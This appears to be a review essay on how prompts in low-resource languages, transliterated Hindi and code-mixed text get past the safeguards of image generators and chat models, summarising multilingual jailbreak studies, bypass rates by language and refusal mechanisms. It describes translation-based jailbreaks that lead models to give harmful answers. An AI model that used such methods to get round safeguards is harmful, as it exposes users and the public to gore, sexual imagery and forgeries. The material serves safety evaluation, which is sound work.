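# Non-English, Low-Resource and Code-Mixed Prompts against Safety-Tuned Image Generators

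## Image generator safeguards and what a change of language does to them

An image generator is a model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, and the generator inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most people use them for illustration, design and amusement, but some ask for gore, sexual pictures of real people or forged news photographs. Developers add safeguards to prevent this. They built many of these safeguards in English, using English word lists, filters trained on English prompts and English examples that teach models to refuse. Users write in hundreds of languages. An unsafe request in Hausa, or in Hindi typed with Latin letters, may get past a safeguard that would have caught it in English. The model may also fail to interpret the request and return a meaningless picture. A low count of harmful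 images can therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model could not interpret the prompts.

### Low-resource languages, transliteration and code-mixing

A low-resource language is one with little text in the data that developers train models on. Such a language can still have many speakers. Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, but the web has far less text in Hausa than in Dutch. A language can also be low-resource for one model and not for another. Chinese is plentiful in the training data of large language models but was scarce in the captions used to train early Western image generators, so a chat model may easily handle a Chinese sentence for which an early image generator produces a nonsensical image.

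Transliteration means writing a language in another script. Hindi has its own script, Devanagari, but many speakers type it in Latin letters on their phones, with no standard spelling. The word for "flower" may appear as *phool* or *phul*. Software that recognises the Devanagari word may not recognise either Latin spelling.

Linguists often use *code-switching* for moving from one language to another, for instance from a sentence in English to one in Hindi. *Code-mixing* is the narrower practice of combining languages within a single sentence. In "mujhe ek red car ki photo chahiye" ("I want a photo of a red car"), the grammar is Hindi, but "red", "car" and "photo" are English. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms, but the difference matters for filters because a code-mixed prompt may not contain any whole sentence in one language, as code-switched text does. Code-mixed prompts are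 often written in one script, so they frequently involve transliteration too.

### The route of a prompt through a deployed system

When a user asks a commercial service for a gory picture, whether in English or Hindi, the request typically passes through a text filter, a rewriting step, a tokenizer, a text encoder, the generator and an image classifier. Some products order these stages differently, and some merge or omit stages.

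A text filter judges the prompt before the system makes an image. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,432 unsafe prompts, divides the usual filters into blacklists and classifiers. A blacklist checks the prompt for a fixed set of forbidden words. An English blacklist does not catch the Hindi request unless someone adds the Hindi words, in Devanagari and in every common Latin spelling. A classifier turns the prompt into numerical features and looks for patterns it learned from labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues note that classifiers depend heavily on those examples and generalise poorly to unfamiliar risky content. They are referring to new kinds of harm, but a language missing from the examples presents much the same difficulty.

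Newer services use a language model to filter prompts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of its 2026 generators, a language model checks each request against policy before it reaches the image model. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent behind prompts, then checks all text and images that go into the generator. Filters of this kind can understand Hindi, so their main weakness is poor comprehension rather than limited vocabulary, and they are more likely to fail in low-resource languages. The filter miss rate is the share of prompts flagged in English that pass the same filter in another language or a mix of languages.

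Some services use a language model to rewrite the prompt by translating, expanding or softening it. Translation into English can make the later English safeguards effective again, but it can also give the generator a clear version of a request that the filter missed in the original language.

The tokenizer splits the prompt into the word pieces that a model processes. Developers derive the list of pieces from training text. If that text is mostly English, the tokenizer keeps common English words whole but breaks Hindi words into fragments that carry little meaning alone.

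The **text encoder** turns the pieces into vectors, the lists of numbers that steer the image. CLIP, the encoder in the first versions of Stable Diffusion, learned by matching pictures to captions, most of them in English. Its vectors for English words with related meanings tend to be close together. The vectors for a Hindi prompt may be close to those of its English translation or far from them, and that distance affects both the picture and the later safeguards.

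Some safeguards work on these vectors directly. SAFREE takes a list of unsafe terms, finds the main directions in which their vectors point, and removes from each prompt whatever lies along those directions. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured the coverage of such a list. They wrote 30 unsafe terms for each of seven categories, including violence and self-harm, and computed the *k* leading directions of the terms' vectors. Coverage is the average share of a term vector's squared length that falls inside the space the safeguard removes. It is calculated by averaging ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖² over the terms being tested, where U is the matrix of the leading directions and v is a term's vector.

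Coverage depended on the list. When Park and colleagues drew two separate samples of terms from one category, the samples gave different directions, and the difference was large for small samples. They also left out one category at a time and computed the directions from the other six. Coverage of the omitted category was far below coverage of the six, and adding directions did not eliminate the difference. They did not vary the language, so applying these results to Hindi is an inference. A list that covers unlisted terms in its own language this unevenly will probably do worse on terms from another language.

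Lengthening the list with words from many languages, the obvious fix, makes the safeguard interfere more with harmless prompts. Park and colleagues found that removing more directions increasingly distorted harmless prompts on subjects close to the unsafe ones in the encoder's space, such as medical emergencies and combat sports. A simple classifier for separating unsafe terms from harmless ones wrongly flagged 27.0% of the harmless terms from these neighbouring subjects, against 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms.

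**Generator.** A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, with the encoder's vectors steering each step. A multimodal language model combines language and image generation in one system. OpenAI adopted this design in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in GPT-4o and able to apply everything the model has learned to the picture. Such a generator inherits the language model's command of Hindi, which helps it with both harmless and harmful requests.

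Safety tuning adjusts the weights of these models. Developers can also clean the training data beforehand. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in the data for ChatGPT Images 2.5. A generator trained on very little gore will draw it badly whether the prompt is in English or Hindi, so this protection should work across languages better than a word list does.

**Image classifier.** The last safeguard is a classifier that checks the finished image. It ignores the prompt, so changing the prompt's language should not affect it. However, a classifier trained on English-language material may miss harmful writing inside the image, such as a slogan on a placard, or a gesture that only people in one country find offensive. If the classifier also uses the prompt, a change of language can affect it too.

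### Concept erasure, preference tuning and refusal training

Safety tuning is any change to a model's weights meant to stop it from producing harmful images. SAFREE steers the generation process without changing the weights, so it is not safety tuning. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that existing methods of both kinds share a weakness, which is that they reduce a complex idea of safety to a single text embedding, a vector for the name or description of the unwanted concept. If that text is English, how well the safeguard works in other languages depends on how close to it the encoder places the same concept in those languages.

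Concept erasure edits or fine-tunes a generator so that it no longer draws a named concept, often by making the name produce a harmless or empty picture. The erasure should hold in any language if it removes the generator's ability to draw the concept, but if it only breaks the link from the English word, other prompts, such as a Hindi word for the concept, may still produce it.

Some recent methods train the generator with a reward instead of a fixed substitution. *ForceForget* (2026) scores the pictures the generator produces during training and adjusts it towards higher scores. One part of the score guards against removing too much. A captioning model describes the picture, a filter deletes sexual keywords from the caption, and CLIP measures how well the picture matches what remains. For example, a picture captioned as a nude woman with blond hair is scored on how well it fits "a woman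 with blond hair". Because the reward is based on the picture, the method is less tied to any particular wording of the prompt. But the keywords and captions are in English, as are the prompts used to generate training images in the paper's examples.

In preference tuning, which SafetyDPO uses, the developer collects pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one harmful and one harmless, and adjusts the weights so that the harmless one becomes more likely. The developer does not have to name a single concept to suppress, but the generator still learns its preference from the vectors of the training prompts. The preference should therefore carry over to a Hindi prompt that yields similar vectors, but the older behaviour may return if the vectors are distant and still evoke the subject. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences, including SafetyDPO and several forms of concept erasure, and found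 that they had difficulty suppressing several kinds of harmful content at once, even without a change of language.

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline unsafe requests. In ChatGPT, users reach the image tool through the chat model, which OpenAI (2025) called a first line of defence because its safety training allows it to refuse before image generation starts. Refusal learned in English can extend to Hindi if the model represents a request similarly in both languages. The danger arises when a model understands a language well enough to carry out a request but not well enough to recognise it as one it learned to refuse.

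### The three outcomes and the bypass rate

An unsafe prompt can have three outcomes. A safeguard can stop it by blocking the request, blocking the picture or making the generator draw something harmless. The system can produce the harmful image the user asked for. Or there can be a comprehension failure, in which the model does not understand the prompt and produces a garbled or unrelated picture.

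Safety evaluations often count a model's failure to understand a prompt as a success. OpenAI ran prompts designed to elicit forbidden pictures through its complete system. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a harmful image that would have reached the user. The 77.0% includes any images in which the model misread the request, as well as those in which it understood the request and toned it down. Misreadings are probably rare when a strong model is given plain English, but they could account for most of the safe images in a language the model barely handles. The system card gives no results by language.

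Blocking accounted for 89.1% of outcomes for sexual content, and safe images for 10.4%. For political content, the figures were 9.2% and 90.4%. OpenAI does not report how many prompts were blocked by checks on the text and how many by checks on the finished picture. The protection against sexual content should largely survive translation if the picture checks did most of the blocking, but there is less reason for confidence if the text checks did.

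Automatic judges make the confusion worse. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) examined distorted images that several generators had produced from unsafe prompts and found that an automated moderation tool labelled 99.4% of them safe. The label is correct for the images themselves, but it becomes misleading when an evaluator credits the safeguards for it.

A simple identity keeps the causes apart:

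**B = (1 − f) × c × (1 − s)**

The bypass rate B is the share of unsafe prompts that yield a harmful image of what the user asked for. A text filter or a refusal stops a share f of unsafe prompts. The model understands a share c of the prompts that remain, and safety tuning suppresses the harm in a share s of those it understands. Refusal training is a form of safety tuning, but a refusal ends the request before any image exists, so its effect counts toward f, while s covers concept erasure and preference tuning. Each share applies only to the prompts left over from the step before, so B = (1 − f) × c × (1 − s).

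The formula does not include checks made after a picture is generated. If an image classifier then blocks a share g of the harmful pictures, the rate at which they reach users falls to B × (1 − g). If the classifier works equally well on pictures from prompts in every language, it lowers all the rates in the same proportion, so a language with twice the bypass rate of English still has twice the rate after filtering.

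The numbers in this table are invented to show how the identity behaves. The column for stopped prompts includes both those that a filter or refusal stopped and those for which safety tuning suppressed the harm.

| Invented case | f | c | s | Stopped | Comprehension failure | Harmful image (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 93.3% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Partly understood language | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 44.0% | 42.0% | 14.0% |
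| Barely understood language | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.5% | 90.2% | 4.3% |

For English the calculation is 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.057. The rate is low but above zero, as it is in practice. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that every AI tool produced convincing false content in 2026 tests on US election falsehoods, presumably with English prompts. A fair test of another language therefore needs an English rate for comparison, from the same system and the same set of requests.

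In the partly understood language, the bypass rate rises to 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.50, or 14%, because the safeguards are weaker, even though the model fails to understand most of the prompts that reach it. In the barely understood language, the rate is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.90, or about 4.3%. That language looks safer than English by the bypass rate alone, although the filter stopped only one prompt in twenty and safety tuning suppressed the harm in only one understood prompt in ten.

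Dividing B by c gives (1 − f) × (1 − s), the bypass rate that the same safeguards would allow if the model understood every prompt that reached it. This rate is 6% for English, 35% for the partly understood language and 85.5% for the barely understood one. To calculate it, an evaluator has to estimate c, either by checking whether each picture relates to its prompt or by testing whether the model can draw harmless prompts in the same language. Neither check is perfect. For example, a harmless prompt about a dog may use more common words than an unsafe one, in which case the second check would overstate how much the model understands.

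A low bypass rate that results from poor comprehension is also unlikely to last. If a new version of the generator raised c from 0.05 to 0.40 in the barely understood language and nothing else changed, including the safeguards, the bypass rate would rise from 4.3% to 34.2%. There is some evidence that harm grows with ability in this way. Zhang and colleagues gave their unsafe prompts to eight open models and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of two pictures showed the intended harm. The average success rate was 79.0% for the old Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3, and they attribute the general pattern to stronger models following instructions better. Their selection of prompts somewhat favours that conclusion, because they had used Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX to remove prompts that did not produce the intended content. HiDream, a strong model that was not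 used to select prompts, still reached 90.3%.

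## Chat models tested with unsafe requests in low-resource languages

Image-generation researchers took the question of whether English safety training covers other languages from research on chat models. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 unsafe instructions in AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages. They gave each version to GPT-4, translated the reply back into English and labelled it by hand as a harmful answer, a refusal or an unclear reply. They did not disguise the requests in any other way.

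GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 0.96% of the English instructions. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that GPT-4 answered harmfully in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). This combined rate measures the risk from an attacker who tries one language after another, but it overstates the risk in any single language. The combined rate was 21.9% for four mid-resource languages and 11.0% for four high-resource languages.

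The rates varied widely by language. The last column of this table shows harmful answers as a share of all replies except the unclear ones.

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear reply | Harmful share of clear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% | 6.6% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 75.6% |
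| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 48.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86.2% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 46.6% |

Hmong seems about half as risky as Zulu in the first column, mainly because two-thirds of GPT-4's replies to Hmong instructions were unclear. GPT-4 refused fewer than one Hmong instruction in twenty. In unclear replies to low-resource languages, it repeated phrases, translated the request into English instead of answering it, or misread it, for example by mistaking a computer script for a theatre script. Leaving these replies out serves the same purpose as dividing B by c in the identity for the bypass rate, although here comprehension comes first, because a chat model has to recognise a request before it can refuse it on its merits.

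Shortly afterwards, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, reported a similar pattern and distinguished two settings. In the unintentional setting, people ask a dangerous question in their own language without trying to evade safeguards. In the intentional setting, an attacker adds an English instruction meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. Deng and colleagues tested both with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages.

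In the unintentional setting, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave unsafe replies to 0.63% of the English prompts, 4.34% of those in other high-resource languages and 14.92% of those in low-resource languages. For GPT-4 the rates were 0.95%, 3.60% and 10.16%. Deng and colleagues report that the risk was roughly three times as high in low-resource languages as in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the other high-resource languages. Compared with English, it was more than ten times as high for both models.

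In the intentional setting, the rates were far higher and differed less between languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 72.06% of English prompts and 80.92% of non-English prompts, while GPT-4 did so for 28.25% and 40.71%. Among the non-English languages, the rates varied little with resource level. When Deng and colleagues also translated the attacker's instruction, ChatGPT's unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the steepest fall in low-resource languages. They attributed the fall to the model no longer fully understanding the instruction.

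Much of the gap between the 79% in one paper and the 10% in the other comes from the choice of languages and the combined count. Both teams tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and their results for Bengali were close. Yong and colleagues measured 13.3% and Deng and colleagues 12.7%, though the two teams used different prompts and translators. They also classified Bengali differently, Yong and colleagues as a mid-resource language and Deng and colleagues as a low-resource one.

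Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, gave separate names to the two things that happen when a chat model receives an unsafe request in a low-resource language. The "harmfulness curse" is that the model gives more harmful answers. The "relevance curse" is that more of its answers have nothing to do with the request. They measured each with its own rate:

**Harmful rate = harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)**

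**Following rate = 1 − irrelevant answers / all answers**

AdvBench prompts were machine-translated and given to GPT-4, which also classified the replies. The following rate is the share of replies that were relevant to the prompt, and the harmful rate is the share of those relevant replies that were harmful. In nine high-resource languages, the harmful rate was between 0% and 2% and the following rate between 98% and 100%. In nine low-resource languages, the harmful rate ranged from 25% to 38% and averaged 30%, while the following rate averaged 74%. Multiplying the two rates for each language gives the share of all prompts that led to a harmful answer, which averages about 22%. Counting only harmful answers per prompt therefore understates the weakness in refusals, because the total includes prompts that got irrelevant answers.

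### Why models refuse less often

Yong et al. and Deng et al. gave much the same explanation. A model learns many languages from web text during pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers add safety training later, mostly in English, so the model can carry out requests in languages in which it has had little training to refuse. If this is the whole explanation, adding safety examples in those languages should close the gap with English.

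Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 50 English examples and their translations into nine other languages, 500 examples in all. Of these, 30% were unsafe requests with safe replies and the rest were ordinary questions. Fine-tuning cut the average unsafe rate in the nine languages from 10.19% to 3.95% in the unintentional setting and from 80.92% to 60.00% in the intentional one. As they raised the proportion of safety examples, the model became safer but scored lower on general tests of reasoning and language understanding. They suspect the scores fell because the safety replies were too curt, since most only declined and gave a brief reason.

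Shen and colleagues had much less success with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They started from the 7-billion-parameter version without safety training and used the same translated examples in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model on human preferences to score replies, then trains the chat model to produce replies that score highly. The table gives the harmful rate at each stage and for Meta's own safety-trained chat version.

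| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap opened when training worked better in one group than in the other, even though the training data was balanced. Reinforcement learning also undid some of the gains from fine-tuning, probably because the scoring model was unreliable in low-resource languages. It picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance.

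Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably stems mainly from a shortage of low-resource text in pretraining, but their direct evidence is weak. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and the rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages fell from 70.6% to 68.2%. The rate in high-resource languages fell by the same 2.4 points, so the gap did not narrow. They had also machine-translated the training examples, and poor translations into languages such as Kamba could have weakened the fine-tuning regardless of the model's pretraining.

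The two sets of experiments are compatible if safety examples help only in languages a model already understands fairly well. ChatGPT answered many questions in Bengali and Swahili before its extra training. Llama 2 followed instructions poorly in all ten languages at the start. Even Meta's chat version followed them only 36.8% of the time in the low-resource group, compared with 90.8% in the other group. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

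Later work looked inside the models to see what happens when refusal fails. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They rarely refused harmless requests in either group of languages, so they had not simply stopped following instructions.

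Aziz and colleagues then asked whether the models had failed to recognise the harm or had recognised it without refusing. A language model turns a prompt into a long vector *h*, which changes from layer to layer. They averaged the vectors for harmful prompts (μ_H) and for harmless ones (μ_N) in high-resource languages, and took the direction from one average to the other:

**v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖**

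The harmfulness score of a prompt is *h*ᵀ*v*, which measures how far its vector extends along that direction. Removing the direction from the models' vectors stopped most refusals in high-resource languages, which suggests that refusal depends on the direction. The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages, and fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

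Aziz and colleagues tested a remedy that takes less computation than retraining. They built a small classifier on the existing vectors and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The system then strengthened the refusal direction for prompts it judged harmful and removed it for the others. In low-resource languages, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points in the unmodified models to 54.5. The models still answered some harmful prompts after the direction had been strengthened.

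Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found a similar mechanism in three open models of similar size, but in Yoruba and Zulu, simple classifiers applied to the models' late layers could barely distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues could still separate them in Yoruba, but they used vectors from an earlier layer. Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with translated harmful prompts rose from about 8% to over 70% as language resources fell. The second figure is probably too high, because Ifebi and colleagues discarded replies that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but counted every other reply that was not a refusal as compliance. A fluent reply on another subject would therefore have counted.

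### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests, which cover newer models and many more prompts, show that the amount of text available in a language is a poor guide to how safe a model is in it. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 entries in twelve languages, including both translations and material written by native speakers. Its vulnerability scores give more weight to severe harms, and lower scores mean safer behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.95 in English, 7.87 in Serbian and 28.27 in Hungarian, although the paper classes both Serbian and Hungarian as medium-resource. GPT-4o also did worst in Hungarian. Gemini 2.0 Flash varied less, between about 27 and 35, but was more vulnerable than the other two in most languages.

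Some chat models are less safe in English than in low-resource languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on the MultiJail prompts, each configuration being one model at one sampling setting, and collected 1.9 million responses. They found that 22 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. This count exaggerates how common the pattern is, since 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok, xAI's model, at different settings. Of the other six, four were DeepSeek and two were Claude. GPT models often followed the older pattern and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

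Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether poor comprehension explained why Grok looked safer in Bengali than in English. They had another model sort Grok's safe replies into genuine ones and ones that reflected poor comprehension. Only 2.2% fell into the second group, and after correction Grok was still 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in every low-resource language. They have no explanation for the reversal, though they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

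They also tried to separate the influence of the model, the language and the individual prompt. For model *j*, prompt *i* and language *L*, they estimated the chance of a safe reply as

**P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])**

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ is the change in it for that language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of that one prompt in that language. α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations do not account for the general pattern. They do spoil individual prompts, as when one translation changed hot-wiring a car to warming it. The same can happen when prompts are translated for an image generator, which may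 then produce a harmless picture because it correctly followed a mistranslated prompt.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to image generation. It tested eleven open models that take images as input but answer in text, using 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. The harm lies mainly in the text in half of the pairs and mainly in the image in the other half. On average, attacks succeeded about as often in English and Chinese, which the paper counts as high-resource (39.3%), as in the other eight languages (40.0%).

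The average combines two opposite effects. When the harm was in the text, the models were less safe in the other eight languages (47.9%) than in English and Chinese (44.1%). When the harm was in the picture, they were less safe in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other eight (31.7%). Shi and colleagues attribute the second result to differences in comprehension. In one of their examples, a model correctly read an English prompt and the writing in the accompanying picture and gave a harmful answer, but it misread the Arabic version and gave a harmless, irrelevant one.

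They also compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the harm was in the text, the success rate of attacks fell from 67.8% to 23.8% in English and Chinese, and from 70.3% to 35.7% in the other languages. Safety improved in both groups, but the gap between them grew from 2.5 percentage points to 7.0 and then to 11.9. Within each generation, larger models also brought bigger safety gains in English and Chinese than in the other languages. This pattern may not hold for other developers' models, since Google's Gemma 3 was less safe in English and Chinese than in the rest. The results also don't show what happens in a low-resource language like Hausa, because the eight other languages include French, German and Spanish.

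Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) report the clearest case of poor comprehension being mistaken for safety in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. They tested models that accept both text and images, using harmful written requests in several languages, each paired with a plain black image. One model, PALO, is built on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, and gained much of its ability in other languages from translated examples late in training. It gave unsafe replies to 6% of requests in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, and its rates in English, Spanish, French and Chinese were several times higher. But it also refused few of the Bengali and Urdu requests. Many of its replies described things that were not in the image or repeated filler text, and the automatic judge marked them safe. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure".

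Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data at every stage of training, showed the reverse, with its lowest unsafe rate in English (3%) and its highest in Bengali (16%). The two models differ in more than their knowledge of languages, so the comparison cannot prove that better comprehension exposed the weakness. PALO's low refusal rate is stronger evidence, because a working safeguard would have produced refusals in Bengali.

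It is still unclear whether safety declines outside English because of the model, the separate classifiers around it, or both, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The brief recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. It deals with weapons and cyberattacks, but the advice also applies to an image service, where a text filter may fail in Hausa while the chat model behind it still refuses.

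### How far the findings carry over to image generators

The parallel is closest in services such as ChatGPT, where requests reach the image tool through a chat model. There is no obvious reason for that model to refuse unsafe requests in Zulu more reliably when the user wants a picture. The remedies should also apply. A developer could adjust the chat model's refusal threshold with a few dozen examples in each language, as Aziz and colleagues did, without changing the generator.

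Some replies that are harmless from a chat model could also become dangerous when the model writes prompts for an image generator. GPT-4 answered many Hmong and Guarani instructions by only translating them into English, and Yong and colleagues counted those replies as unclear. If a chat model did the same with an unsafe image request, the generator would receive that request in English.

An image generator may also need to understand less of a prompt than a chat model does to produce something harmful. A harmful text answer usually has to carry out the instruction, and Yong and colleagues did not count replies in which GPT-4 only explained a sensitive word. An image generator that recognizes only two words of a sentence, one for a person and one for an injury, may already draw the gory picture the user wanted, so the chat results could understate the risk from such simple requests. A forged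 news photograph depends on who is doing what to whom, so partial understanding would more often produce the wrong picture.

The chat-model results are less applicable to generators such as the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which have a text encoder instead of a chat model. These generators cannot refuse, so they have no refusal threshold that an unsafe prompt could fail to reach. The chat experiments did not test anything comparable to concept erasure or preference tuning. An encoder trained mostly on English captions also handles other languages far less well than GPT-4 did in 2023. PALO, which produced few harmful results in Bengali and showed little evidence of a working safeguard, is probably a better comparison for such a generator than GPT-4.

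The comparison between chat models and image generators fails once there is an output to inspect, because a picture needs no translation. Yong and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues all translated the chat models' replies into English before judging them, and an English-speaking attacker would have to do the same to use a Zulu answer. With an image generator, the attack is easier because the attacker can write the request with a translation tool and use the result immediately.

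A classifier that checks a chat model's answers has to handle the language they are in, and automatic judges do this better in some languages than in others. The Frontier Model Forum cites joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The AI judges' ratings differed from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. An image classifier mostly avoids this problem because it judges the picture, not the prompt.

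Telling a comprehension failure from a working safeguard requires comparing the picture with the request, so evaluators need to know what the request says. Researchers who translated their prompts from English can check the originals, but a company monitoring real traffic in Hausa has no English original and needs people or models that read Hausa well enough to say what the user asked for.

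## What text encoders make of prompts in fourteen languages

An image generator with no chat model in front of it works from the vectors its text encoder makes from the prompt, so changing the prompt's language first affects how much of its meaning those vectors keep. Researchers can measure this with harmless prompts, which shouldn't trigger safeguards. If a generator draws a snowy forest when someone asks in Finnish for a photo of a Brazilian woman, the encoder has lost the subject, and it would probably lose an unsafe subject too.

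Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, ran such a test with 171 cultural identities, such as German, Sudanese and Japanese. They put each identity into three short templates, such as "A photo of a German person", with "person", "woman" and "man", which gave 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these prompts into Russian, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Amharic, Chinese, Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Finnish. Seven open models generated a picture for every prompt in every language, about 150,000 in all.

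Each prompt carries two cues, which the paper calls the semantics (the identity the prompt names) and the surface (the language it is written in). A model that understands a request for a Brazilian woman should draw one whether the request is in Finnish or Arabic.

### The surface-over-semantics score

The score compares a picture with two averages:

**SoS = cos(sem, e) − cos(sur, e)**

An image encoder turns the picture into a vector *e*. The vector *sem* is the average for all pictures of the identity named in the prompt, and *sur* is the average for all pictures from prompts in the same language. Both averages include pictures from all seven models. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 when the directions are identical. A positive score means that the picture is closer to the average for the identity than to the average for the language, and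 a negative score means the opposite.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each. Let the average Brazilian picture be (0.8, 0.6) and the average picture from Finnish prompts (0.6, 0.8). A Finnish request for a Brazilian woman produces a picture with the vector (0.28, 0.96). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of the matching numbers:

- similarity to the Brazilian average: 0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.800
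- similarity to the Finnish-prompt average: 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936
- score: 0.800 − 0.936 = −0.136

The picture follows the language more than the identity.

The calculation uses no text, so it does not depend on how well another model processes Amharic. This is an advantage over CLIPScore, the usual measure, which compares a picture with a written caption. However, a negative score can have two causes. The model may have linked the language to a culture, for instance by drawing everyone in saris when the prompt is in Hindi, or it may have failed to interpret the language at all and drawn the same kind of odd picture for every prompt in it.

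To validate the score, three annotators with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds chose the best fit for each of 450 pictures from five cultures: the one in the prompt, the one matching the prompt's language, and three random alternatives. The score matched the majority choice 74.0% of the time, compared with 78.2% for CLIPScore. Without the English prompts, the score did better than CLIPScore, at 79.1% compared with 76.3%. The annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.551, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though they mostly disagreed about the random alternatives.

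When the score marked a picture as following the language, the annotators agreed in 94.8% of cases. Accuracy varied widely by language, from 51% for English, 53% for French and 67% for Hindi and Korean to 96% for Chinese and Turkish and 100% for Spanish. Each figure is based on few pictures, so small differences between languages mean little.

### Results by model and language

Six of the seven models had a negative average, and only AltDiffusion had a positive one, at 0.05. Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest at −0.048, Kandinsky 2.1 averaged −0.043, and Kandinsky 3 was almost neutral at −0.007.

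Holtermann and colleagues call a model's surface tendency strong in a language when its median score there is in the lowest quarter of all model-language pairs. Every model except AltDiffusion had a strong tendency in at least two languages, and some had one in as many as six. About a quarter of the pairs will meet this definition however good or bad the models are, so it identifies the worst cases but doesn't measure how bad they are. FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model that its developer does not advertise as multilingual, did worst in Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

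Holtermann and colleagues had a vision-language model describe every picture, then looked for words unusually common in the descriptions for one language. Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its pictures for Finnish prompts, often in snowy forests. Stable Diffusion 3 drew arid, sandy scenes for many Amharic prompts. Kandinsky 3 produced butterflies and dreamlike fantasy scenes for prompts in Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic. The butterflies look like a failure to interpret the prompts, since they are not a common association with all six languages. They suggest that Kandinsky 3's near-neutral average score partly hides such failures.

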